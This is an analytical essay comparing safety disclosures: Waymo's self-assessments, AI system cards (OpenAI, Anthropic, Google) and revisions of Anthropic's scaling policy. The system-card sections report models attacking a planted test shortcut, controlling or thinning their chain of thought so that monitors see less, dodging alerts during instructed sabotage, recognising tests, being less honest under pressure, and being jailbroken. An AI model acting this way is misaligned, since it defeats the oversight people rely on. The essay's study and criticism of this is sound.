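About five weeks after the 2020 edition appeared, Waymo published its crash figures in a separate paper. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel et al., 2020) covered 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix. VentureBeat reported that Waymo's cars were involved in 18 accidents, or one every 340,000 miles. Waymo also disclosed 29 occasions on which a human driver took control and probably prevented an accident. Including those, the rate is one every 130,000 miles. Disclosing them was candid, because Waymo could have left them out and reported a much better figure. The company must already have held most of this data when it released the September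 report.

The VSSA never included the crash figures, so Waymo can't have moved them out of it. Waymo seems to have treated the VSSA as an introduction and put its evidence elsewhere. In an application to run cars without test drivers, Waymo called its safety report an "overview" and supplemented it with other documents. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), a technical paper from the same month as the crash figures, covers hazard analysis, scenario tests and simulated deployments.

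Later papers continued the pattern. Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023) introduced a paper on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. Waymo wrote that a safety case needs "much more detail and context" than companies usually disclose in their safety reports. Simpson had made much the same complaint five years earlier. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) presented a paper on the twelve criteria the company applies before a major software update or a move into a new area. Waymo (2025) also offers downloadable crash counts and comparisons with human drivers, and a dated log of releases and corrections.

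A researcher who scored only Waymo's VSSAs would therefore conclude that the company had published almost nothing about its crashes, although it had published more about them than most of its rivals had. Conversely, someone who read only the papers might wrongly assume that state officials and consumers, for whom NHTSA intended the VSSA, were seeing the same evidence.

Given the timing, it is unclear whether Waymo would have published bad figures. Brad Templeton, a commentator who once worked on Google's car project, praised the 2020 release in *New Waymo data shows superhuman safety* but wrote that Waymo could be so open "because the numbers are good". He added that he would now assume that less transparent rivals were doing worse, which is the inference that is supposed to start unraveling. The theory also implies that a company will stay quiet until it has something good to show, which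 fits three years of VSSAs without a crash count. Regular data files offer some protection against this selective disclosure, because readers would notice if Waymo stopped releasing them after a bad quarter.

### The federal index

NHTSA's index of VSSAs offers a rough way to follow the whole group of companies. Of the 16 disclosures Williams counted in June 2019, ten were among the 26 that NHTSA listed in August 2026, and five were among the nine dead links. The remaining one, a joint disclosure from Mercedes-Benz and Bosch, was no longer on the page.

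Most of the dead links belonged to companies that had closed or given up on self-driving, such as Argo AI, Starsky Robotics and Uber. Their documents would be among the most useful for a study of drift, because they would show how companies described their safety while their programs were failing. A sample of the current index consists mainly of surviving companies, though the index still lists Apple, which abandoned its car project in 2024, and Ike, a trucking start-up that Nuro bought in 2020.

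Tesla is on neither list, although it began carrying robotaxi passengers in Austin in 2025. In late 2024 NHTSA combined its index with California's permit list and federal crash reports and found 59 companies active in the field, only 27 of which had ever published a VSSA.

In 2018, NHTSA expected 60 companies to publish disclosures every year. It had lowered that estimate to 20 by the early 2020s, and in February 2025 it cut it to four. The agency explained that an average of four companies a year had published over the previous three years, slightly more than the average since 2017. The cut partly corrected an unrealistic forecast, but the agency's own lists also show a slowdown. Sixteen disclosures appeared in the first 21 months, and the 2026 page shows only 20 more from the following seven years. Many of the companies that wanted to publish had presumably done so by 2019.

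In 2018 NHTSA assumed that each company would file one VSSA a year, which would have produced a long series for each. In 2025 it assumed that none of the 27 companies would update its VSSA in the next three years.

There are signs that companies had been revising their documents without the agency noticing. The 2025 filing includes a table of publication dates with no entry for 2017, the year of Waymo's first report, and only two for 2018 and 2019 combined, even though 16 disclosures existed by June 2019. Six entries in the table have no date, and NHTSA had left out companies that no longer operated in the United States, which may explain the gap. But NHTSA may instead have recorded the date of whichever version it found on each company's website, which would mean that several companies besides Waymo had replaced an older VSSA with a newer one. An index that links only to the latest version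 doesn't show these replacements, so researchers who want to compare editions have to look for old copies themselves.

### The Tempe crash and the case for review

In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had not published a voluntary safety self-assessment (VSSA) by then, or by that September, when Laing found only three, from Waymo, GM and Ford. Uber had published one by June 2019, but the link to it no longer works.

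In 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but has no power to regulate, recommended that NHTSA require companies to submit self-assessments. It also recommended that NHTSA continually evaluate the submissions and decide whether they were adequate.

The recommendations address different faults, and the first would achieve little without the second. A requirement to submit would have covered companies such as Uber that had not submitted an assessment. But if NHTSA had kept the 2017 guidance, with its open format and emphasis on summaries, Uber could have complied by submitting a brochure. To prevent this, someone at the agency would have had to read the document, ask how Uber kept its test drivers attentive, and reject a vague answer, which would have taken more than an hour per document.

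Laing reported that by September 2018 the House had passed a bill that would have made safety assessments mandatory within two years, and the Senate was considering one that would have required them sooner. Neither bill became law. Heidi King, then NHTSA's deputy administrator, defended the voluntary approach, arguing that nobody had shown a need to regulate.

The NTSB raised the matter again when NHTSA sought to renew the VSSA program in 2024. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, supported the renewal but called it "insufficient" by itself. NHTSA rejected both recommendations. It cited the 2017 guidance, under which the VSSA was voluntary and did not need federal approval, as it did in its answer to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. It added that it was still researching how to evaluate the vehicles' safety objectively. In its 2018 filing, NHTSA had said it intended to update the guidance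 frequently.

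## AI system cards since 2019

NHTSA expected every self-driving company to publish a new VSSA each year, and hardly any did. AI developers publish much more often, because they usually release a system card with each major model and now release several models a year. The cards have become far more specific over time. They also contain plenty of bad news, although companies sometimes put it where few readers will see it. Some of the strongest models have had no card of their own.

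### From short form to launch document

Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 to help people judge whether a model suited a particular use. One of their examples described a program that detects smiles in photographs, with error rates broken down by age and gender. Other researchers proposed related forms. *Knowledge Cards* (2026), a paper on AI documentation, mentions data cards, which record where a dataset came from, and IBM's FactSheets, which deal with a system's trustworthiness. None of these documents had to justify releasing the model.

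Samadi argues in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (2026), a comparison of eight release documents, that OpenAI's GPT-4 card of March 2023 helped establish the modern system card. OpenAI began the card with the model's safety problems. It warned that its countermeasures were limited and sometimes brittle, and that the card's examples could not show the full range of possible harms. It explained the release as a balance between limiting risk, allowing useful applications and learning from how people used the model.

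Later cards tied test results to formal risk levels. In 2024, OpenAI graded GPT-4o's risk in several categories and rated the model "medium" overall because of its persuasiveness. Later that year, it cautioned that its tests of o1 gave only a lower bound on the danger, since better prompting or further training might reveal more ability. Anthropic's Claude 4 card of May 2025 allowed for three conclusions: the model had crossed a danger threshold, it had not, or the company couldn't tell. Anthropic couldn't tell whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so it released the model with the stricter protections.

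Samadi thinks the GPT-4 card expressed a humility that later scorecards sometimes lack, because readers may remember the word "medium" and forget how OpenAI arrived at it. That is a drawback, but a claim that a model falls below a stated threshold is more specific than a general warning about unknown harms.

### Early and recent cards compared

The GPT-4 card relied heavily on vivid examples of risky requests to make its argument. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) consists mostly of measured tests. In one, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted a tempting shortcut in the surrounding test system. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4 percent of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI built the test after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in which similar exercises played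 a central part. The company warned that a rate of zero in this test doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

Anthropic already published results from tests of cheating, hacking, autonomy and weapons knowledge with Claude 4. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also covers what happens inside the model, including signs that it recognised a test but did not mention this in its output. Both names refer to one model, released to the public with extra safeguards as Fable 5 and to vetted partners as Mythos 5.

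Google uses a shorter form. Its Gemini 3 Pro model card of late 2025 is mostly a summary, according to Samadi, and the case for release is in a separate report on weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and manipulation. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), an audit of the three companies, notes that Google published detailed results on whether a monitor can follow the reasoning of Gemini 4 Argon, a 2026 model.

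The companies now explain more of their methods. OpenAI ran jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It drew half of the prompts from an attack program it had not used in training, and reported confidence intervals. It also identified several tests it had built only after Astra's training ended, so the model could not have been trained on them. Anthropic marks which version of its model it used in each test. Google put its methods for Gemini 3 Pro in a third document and disclosed there that some rivals' scores came from the rivals themselves. Anthropic discloses the same about most of its comparisons.

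The recent cards also report results that are worse than the previous model's. The most serious one from OpenAI concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's monitors read this text to catch misbehavior, and a model that could control it might hide a plan. To test this, OpenAI asked models to solve problems while following odd rules about their reasoning, such as alternating uppercase and lowercase letters. In reasoning of similar length, Astra followed the rule 60.9 percent of the time, against 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5's reasoning was denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. In the card for Fable 5.1, that September, Anthropic reported that the new model was less honest under pressure than recent ones and more often followed instructions to assert things it knew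 to be false.

Outside groups have tested OpenAI's models since GPT-4, when the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, checked whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself. Their tests now produce some of the least flattering results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. In every round, often within hours, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, which work on many different forbidden requests, and it expected to find more. OpenAI reported this on page 77 of 80. On the first two pages, it called the safeguards "our most robust yet" and said it had tested them more intensively than for any earlier release. Both statements may be true, but those pages don't mention that the institute broke the safeguards in every round.

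The companies give different reasons for releasing their models. Google said that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any of the critical levels in its framework. Anthropic argued that Fable 5 was safe for general use because new filters pass dangerous requests to a weaker model. OpenAI released Astra despite the trouble with its reasoning because, overall, the model respected restrictions better than its predecessor. Part of the evidence came from a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, where Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor. But OpenAI detected misbehavior by judging the chain of thought, and it had found that Astra's reasoning was often too short or vague to reveal much. Some of the drop in flags may therefore reflect misbehavior that was harder to detect. The test with the planted shortcut doesn't have this weakness, since an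 attack leaves traces in the system.

Readers still can't easily compare companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both measure whether monitors benefit from reading a model's reasoning, but they define the terms differently, as *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* points out. The problem goes well beyond the largest developers. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) counted 947 different section names in a sample of five frontier models' documents and 100 Hugging Face model cards. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them.

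Comparing a company's cards over time is also difficult. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones because its tests and grading keep changing. It partly makes up for this by running older models on the new tests. For Astra, it dropped two prompt-injection tests, which hide malicious instructions in material the model reads, because recent models passed them almost every time. It replaced them with harder tests, so readers lost little information.

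In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy. A forecast like this is about as specific as a safety claim can get, but someone has to check it later. OpenAI had also made forecasts for GPT-5.5, but said it had since changed its method so much that a fair check was not feasible. It promised to prioritize such checks in future cards.

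### Simula's analysis of the Fable 5 card

The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS), part of the Norwegian research institute Simula, made the closest study of a single card. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises the findings. The researchers compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They assessed the reporting but did not test the models.

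Simula found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results. Some of these results depend on Anthropic's internal testing software or proprietary methods, and others on very large computing budgets or on settings that customers can't use. Simula noted that similar practices are common across the industry. According to the system card, only vetted partners had access to Mythos 5, so nobody else could rerun a test of it. Anthropic also ran its own version of BenchCAD, which it lists among the multimodal benchmarks. On June 25, 16 days after publishing the card, it corrected its description of the test, which had included a grading change that it hadn't applied to the published scores. Anyone who had followed the original description would have graded the answers differently from Anthropic.

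Simula's main complaint is that Anthropic reported three safety regressions "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". In tests by the UK AISI, the new model was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. It was also worse at resisting prompt injection and at handling conversations about self-harm. Simula called this the clearest sign that Anthropic had presented the model as better than the evidence showed.

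The complaint about the UK AISI result is the strongest of the three. Anthropic put the institute's alignment tests on page 129. The executive summary doesn't mention the institute and describes the model's behavior as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8 and slightly behind that of Mythos Preview, two recent models. But Simula's summary gives no underlying rates, and a sevenfold increase from 0.1 percent would matter much less than one from 10 percent.

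The charge is only partly fair on self-harm, because Anthropic disclosed the regression in the executive summary. The disclosure came after a statement that the model performed similarly to its predecessors, and Anthropic added that new instructions in its own chat app had largely dealt with the problem. Other companies that build products on the model don't automatically get those instructions, so their users may not get the improvement.

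The evidence on prompt injection is mixed. Anthropic described the model's resistance to attacks as broadly comparable to that of its predecessors. Its scores on coding and computer-use tests fell between those of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, so it did worse than one of them. But it also got the best result yet on an outside benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Simula and Anthropic could both be right about different tests, but the summary describes the good result in more detail.

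Simula found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI's later figures support this. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI printed scores for several generations of models on deliberately difficult prompts. Turned into failure rates, they look like this:

| Type of request | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 6.0% | 6.6% |
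| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 7.5% | 3.8% |
| Hate | 5.7% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 8.3% | 5.5% |
| Gore | 16.9% | 20.0% | 29.2% |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 5.6% | 5.2% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 6.2% | 2.7% |

GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.4 in six of the eight categories and failed the self-harm prompts about six times as often. OpenAI summarized the table by saying that the GPT-5.6 models performed similarly to previous ones except on gore. That is reasonable if the comparison is with GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.6 Sol still failed the self-harm prompts about four times as often as GPT-5.4.

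Some of these changes could be noise. OpenAI gave no sample sizes for the table, but every extremism score is a multiple of 1/53, to within rounding. This suggests that the test had only 53 prompts and that GPT-5.5 failed four of them. If two models were equally good, a gap of four failures to none would still appear about one time in eight. OpenAI also chose prompts that earlier models had handled badly and switched off its other safeguards, so the failure rates don't describe ordinary use.

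Simula identified two problems it considered specific to Anthropic. The first was that the company had stopped disclosing certain details about contamination, which happens when a model's training data includes a test's questions or answers. The card for Mythos Preview, two months earlier, had covered contamination in unusual detail. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, a set of notes on that card, Anthropic had searched its training data and found most of the questions and answers from CharXiv, a test about scientific charts. It then wrote 100 altered versions of the questions. Mythos Preview scored higher on these than on the originals, so it probably had not just memorised the answers.

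Anthropic used CharXiv again for Fable 5, so the same details would still have been useful. The new card has no section headed "contamination", although an appendix contains the blocklist Anthropic used for another test, Humanity's Last Exam. This is the clearest case of drift in Simula's account. But Simula also found that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI or Google did about contamination and about how its model compared with competitors' models. A comparison of the three companies in June would therefore have put Anthropic ahead on contamination disclosure, even though it had become less open about contamination.

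The second problem was a covert safeguard. Anthropic had made Fable 5 less effective at helping people build rival frontier models, without notifying users when this happened. The company disclosed the practice in the original card of June 9. A reader quoted the passage in Hacker News' *System Card*, a discussion thread, including the statement that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Two days later Anthropic replaced the safeguard with one that passes the request to an older model, and rewrote the passage. The changelog records the replacement but not the fact that the first version was invisible to users. Simula was therefore right about the original safeguard, though "covert" needs some qualification because the company had described the measure in a public document.

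### Longer cards and missing cards

The Fable 5 card has 319 pages, which matches the count that circulated in mid-2026. The final version of the GPT-5.6 card, from July 9, has 80 numbered pages. The circulated count of 77 appears to refer to the preview card that OpenAI published on June 26. The circulated count of 26 for the Gemini 3 card depends on which documents are included, because Google divided the material on Gemini 3 Pro among a model card, a risk report and a supplement on methods.

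Anthropic's cards have grown the most. The Claude 4 card had 124 pages, and the Mythos Preview card had 244, according to *Overview*, an online guide to it. Fable 5's card was the longest of the three, and the card for the next version was shorter, at a little over 200 pages.

The growth isn't mainly advertising. The Fable 5 card has 119 pages on alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends. It has 56 pages on capability benchmarks, 42 on the risk tests in Anthropic's safety framework, and 34 on the model's possible welfare.

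Longer system cards don't always give readers the information they need. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that 43 percent of the transcripts from its automated behavior checks showed signs that Claude Mythos 5.2 had recognised a test and let this affect a choice, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objected that the company had said little about how this changed the model's behavior. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results overstate its safety, and readers can't work out by how much from these percentages alone.

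Page counts are also becoming harder to interpret. OpenAI published the Astra card as a web page and later added appendices on two other models and an agent product. In *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's online list, GPT-6.1 Terra has an addendum to the Astra card instead of its own card. OpenAI also revises cards after publication. In September 2026 it corrected Astra's health scores, which it had measured with the wrong settings, and removed a chart "to reduce confusion". It recorded both changes, but readers have to find an old copy to see the chart.

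While some cards grew, others came late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, and published its model card about three weeks later, on April 16. Google had labeled the model experimental, but people were already using it. Also in April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

The most important gap concerned OpenAI's Pro models, which use more computing power to answer each question. On March 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.4 Thinking but published a card only for Thinking. The same gap had existed since at least o3-pro, in 2025. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), an online post, argued that GPT-5.4 Pro was probably the best model in the world for many dangerous tasks, including some in biology and hacking, and inferred from the missing card that OpenAI had run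 no safety tests on it. Readers could not tell whether that was true, since OpenAI may have run tests without publishing them.

OpenAI had reasoned in the GPT-5 card that the ordinary version's results were a good guide to the Pro version, because Pro was the same model working on a problem several times in parallel. This is plausible for a model's tone or politeness but less so for dangerous abilities, because repeated attempts can turn an unreliable skill into a reliable one. If a model completes a task in 30 percent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, at least one of ten will succeed 97 percent of the time. A Pro version that could pick out the successful attempt would be far more dangerous than the ordinary version's test results implied.

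In the April 2026 GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI still relied mainly on the ordinary model's results, but it tested the Pro version separately where it thought the extra computing could materially change the risk.

### Whether danger sells

Many findings in recent cards are alarming, and some people suspect that companies publish them partly to promote their models. A company that says its model is dangerously good at hacking is also saying that the model is very capable, and customers and investors may notice only the second claim.

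The launch of GPT-6 Astra gives this argument some support. In the system card, OpenAI treated the model's hacking ability as a critical risk that required stricter security and constant monitoring. The launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed the model's score of 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of the ability to exploit software flaws, beside its results in mathematics.

Anthropic's disclosures about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 are a more complicated case. The *System Card* (2026) opens by calling the model Anthropic's most capable yet and announcing a "striking leap" in benchmark scores. But Anthropic also held the model back from general release, which it didn't need to do if it only wanted publicity. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, compared this decision with OpenAI's delay of GPT-2 in 2019, which rested on a general worry about a model that turned out to be harmless.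 Mowshowitz argued that the danger was concrete this time, because general access would have given attackers unknown flaws in nearly all the world's software. Forgoing sales makes Anthropic's warning about the model more credible than words alone, but the company may still have benefited commercially, since its partners and rivals also learned that it had an exceptionally strong model.

The argument works much less well for Astra's chain of thought. Most of that finding is unflattering, although the model's control over its reasoning could be called an impressive skill. Astra often produced reasoning that was nearly empty or left out evidence that a monitor needed. When OpenAI instructed it to sabotage a simulated version of the company's own systems, it sometimes avoided the highest level of alert, which would have paged the security team. In the same summary, OpenAI presented wider monitoring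 as one of Astra's main protections, so the disclosure weakened the company's case for that safeguard.

OpenAI stated plainly that monitorability had decreased, listing the finding fifth among the seven points at the top of the card. The next day, the technology site eWeek ran an article on why the model was controversial. *GPT-6 Astra* (Gonzales, 2026) described an "uncomfortable tradeoff" and treated the loss of visibility as more consequential than the gains that OpenAI had highlighted. A company looking for good publicity would have had little reason to publish this result. The same is true of the regressions on self-harm, since handling suicidal users worse than the previous model does not attract customers.

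Even when a company benefits from an alarming disclosure, outsiders may have no other way to learn the facts. OpenAI's sabotage tests used records of its employees' coding sessions and working copies of its internal services, which no independent researcher could have obtained. Outsiders may also depend on companies to disclose mistakes in training. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking*, a newsletter article, describes accidents in which training penalised honest but messy reasoning in three Anthropic models and so taught them to suppress it. Customers could have used those models for years without discovering this, because the resulting reasoning looks fine.

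This reply defends publication, but companies still choose what they publish and where they put it. If danger sells, they should advertise a frightening ability more readily than an ordinary defect. The placement of the UK AISI's findings fits that prediction. They appear on page 77 of one card and page 129 of another, while both companies put their models' advances in hacking in the opening summary. Astra's fifth point is an exception. Readers judging a card's candor will therefore learn more from how it treats ordinary failures, such as bad advice to a distressed user or an overwritten file, than from its account of what the model could do to the world's software.

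## Successive versions of frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework consists mainly of promises about future models, so it contains few test results that a later version could drop. Drift would instead show up as changes to which capability triggers a safeguard, what the safeguard is, or whether the company says it "will" act or only "aims to". Anthropic has revised its framework more often than OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Anthropic's promises have become looser since 2023, but the company now says more about the risks of its models and about what it can't do alone.

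### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a package of safeguards for models of a given capability. Most models of the time needed only ASL-2. A model that could substantially help someone build a biological weapon would need ASL-3, with tighter security and stronger barriers to misuse. Anthropic said that if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time, it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

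The first version also required Anthropic to test a model at every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). The tests had to give warning while a dangerous capability was still a sixfold increase away. If they worked, a model that passed one test should not have been able to become dangerous before the next.

Much of this detail disappeared in October 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0, kept the promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But according to the change log, Anthropic replaced the sixfold buffer with "informal estimates" and dropped a rule that testers spend 1 percent of compute on drawing out a model's abilities. The new version described the results ASL-3 safeguards should achieve instead of listing the controls. A model's ability to survive and copy itself without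 human help had triggered stricter safeguards, but now it only prompted more tests.

Anthropic's reason was that fixed methods go out of date and that the science of testing couldn't support a precise buffer. That is a fair point, since a number that nobody can justify is of little use. But the new standard, to "match expected efforts of potential adversaries", makes a failure much harder to prove than before, when an outsider with access to the records could have shown that Anthropic spent less than 1 percent.

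With the same revision, Anthropic took the unusual step of disclosing four ways in which it had fallen short of version 1.0, which its page of updates still lists (Anthropic, 2026). It finished one round of tests three days late, left basic techniques out of some tests, and had not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer. It had also replaced some of the specified autonomy tasks without updating the policy. The company could report these lapses only because the original rules were specific. Anthropic said that none of them posed more than minimal risk, and concluded that it needed better tracking and a more flexible policy. It then extended the test interval from three months to six.

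Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built a model at the current one. On May 14, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats it covered. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." Anthropic argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model hardly affected the risk, because the main danger came from large numbers of outside users. It announced the change openly, but only eight days before it had to meet the standard for Claude Opus 4, its first model released with ASL-3 protections.

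| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Versions 2.0–2.2 (2024–25) | Versions 3.0–3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Danger levels with tests fixed in advance | Danger levels; Anthropic must argue that a model is far from them | New danger levels; tests not fixed |
| Safeguard | A list of controls for ASL-3; later levels undefined | Required results for ASL-3; later levels still undefined | ASL-3 kept; stronger measures mostly recommended to the industry |
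| Wording | "Commit to pause" | "Public commitment not to train or deploy" | "Will" for reports and existing protections; goals for much of the rest |
| Exception for competitors | An "extreme emergency" | A rival passes a danger level without equivalent safeguards | Duty to delay applies only in two situations |
| Who judges | Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, with board approval in some cases |

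### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, divides safeguards into those the company plans to apply whatever its rivals do and those it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic hopes to promote the recommendations by example and by lobbying, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The two lists can differ widely, as they do on new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. If AI could help moderately resourced groups with expert backing make weapons far deadlier than COVID-19, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" that its model doesn't add to the danger. Making that argument would probably require Security Level 4, a standard from the research institute RAND for keeping state-backed hackers from stealing a model. Anthropic itself promises to apply protections at least as strong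 as its existing ASL-3 protections to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers about the most likely threats.

The previous version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), opened by calling the policy a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The new version omits that sentence. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research group, compare the two versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* and point out that the old promise had a loophole. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 it could also do so if a rival was about to pass a danger level without equivalent safeguards, but it would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

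Before version 3.0, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and reserved the right to weaken them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and promises to delay a model only if the model is "highly capable", meaning it could dramatically speed up AI research, and one of two conditions is met. Either Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or it has strong evidence that all competitors that have one, or are about to, can show that those competitors have contained the risk of catastrophe.

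Suppose Anthropic and two rivals reach this level in the same month, and one of the rivals is careless. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not all of its competitors are safe. If a rival has a better safeguard that costs no more, Anthropic must make a "significant effort" to match it, but it doesn't have to delay. Anthropic gave this situation, a close race with a careless rival, as its reason for the rewrite.

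Version 3.0 also changed the AI research threshold, which determines which models count as highly capable. Since March 2025 the policy had used two levels. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully do the job of a junior, remote-only Anthropic researcher. Anthropic would then have to publish a case that it had reduced the risk from the model pursuing its own goals to an acceptable level. On February 10, 2026, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the lower level and kept only a higher one, which a model would reach if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

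Anthropic has had to clarify that definition repeatedly. In April it explained that it meant a doubling in the pace of AI progress as a whole, not in the productivity of researchers. In July it addressed a case in which shortages of chips or data would have halved the pace of progress, but AI tools kept it at its usual level. AI would have doubled the pace, but Anthropic wouldn't count the threshold as crossed, because progress wouldn't be accelerating. It wrote that the threshold should capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize". Each clarification may be sensible, but the second removes one way of triggering the company's strictest duties.

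### Risk Reports and the Roadmap

Anthropic offered new disclosures in place of the old promises. It will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some that only its staff use. For each kind of catastrophe, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, and discuss whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the company follows its own advice to the industry. It must also explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risk, and report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described in the previous report.

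These requirements go further than a system card, which covers one model at its launch. They also allow Anthropic to state that its models pose a serious risk and that it is going ahead regardless, which would have come close to admitting a violation under the old policy. If the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the danger from rivals' models, the report must be approved by the board and by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the board. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's own assessment is good enough, and the policy requires outside review only in limited circumstances.

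The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists Anthropic's goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic can revise the goals, which are "not hard commitments", though it says it will try not to lower them just because it failed to meet them. Examples in its announcement (Anthropic, 2026) include finding weaknesses in its systems with an internal method that beats the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Another goal is to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search those records for misconduct by people or models.

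By April 2 Anthropic had met two goals, launching its "moonshot" security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. A company can meet either goal by deciding to, and neither shows that its models have become harder to steal. The bug-bounty goal is a better test because Anthropic could try hard and still miss it, although only Anthropic has the figures. To its credit, the company replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals, and it keeps old versions of the Roadmap online so readers can check whether it has lowered its aims.

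### Honest limits or a broken promise

Anthropic bases its defense on its experience with the first two versions. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would produce clear evidence of danger that would persuade other companies and governments to act. But its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests aren't enough to show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results. Federal policy had turned toward competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards that later levels might need were also more than any one company could achieve. RAND describes its highest security standard, Level 5, as "currently not possible".

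Anthropic could have defined the later safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but it said this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit. Williams and Freund considered three other options: Anthropic could keep the promise, pause, and fall behind; keep the promise and then use the loophole, which would tempt it to play down how much risk its own models added; or drop the promise and say why. They disliked the rewrite at first but came to prefer the third option, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place.

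They still had serious objections. Breaking a public promise to pause would have damaged Anthropic's reputation, whereas a Risk Report that admits to high risk will provoke less public reaction. Other companies might copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports. Anthropic would still be assessing its own work, and Williams and Freund thought it could have committed to more, such as a minimum number of staff for the Roadmap's goals.

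Critics object mainly that people had relied on the promise. Mowshowitz quotes a debate in which a critic complained that the original policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some said Anthropic would pause if it couldn't protect its models from state-backed hackers. Habryka believes the employees gained social acceptance for working at Anthropic by giving these assurances.

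After the rewrite, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy clearly stated where the lines were, not that they would never move. The policy's text partly supports him, because Anthropic always reserved the right to revise it. But version 3.0 supports the critics. Anthropic wrote there that its previous policy had committed it to acceptable risk levels "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". This description leaves out the loophole and presents the commitment as unconditional, so it was reasonable for outsiders to read it that way too.

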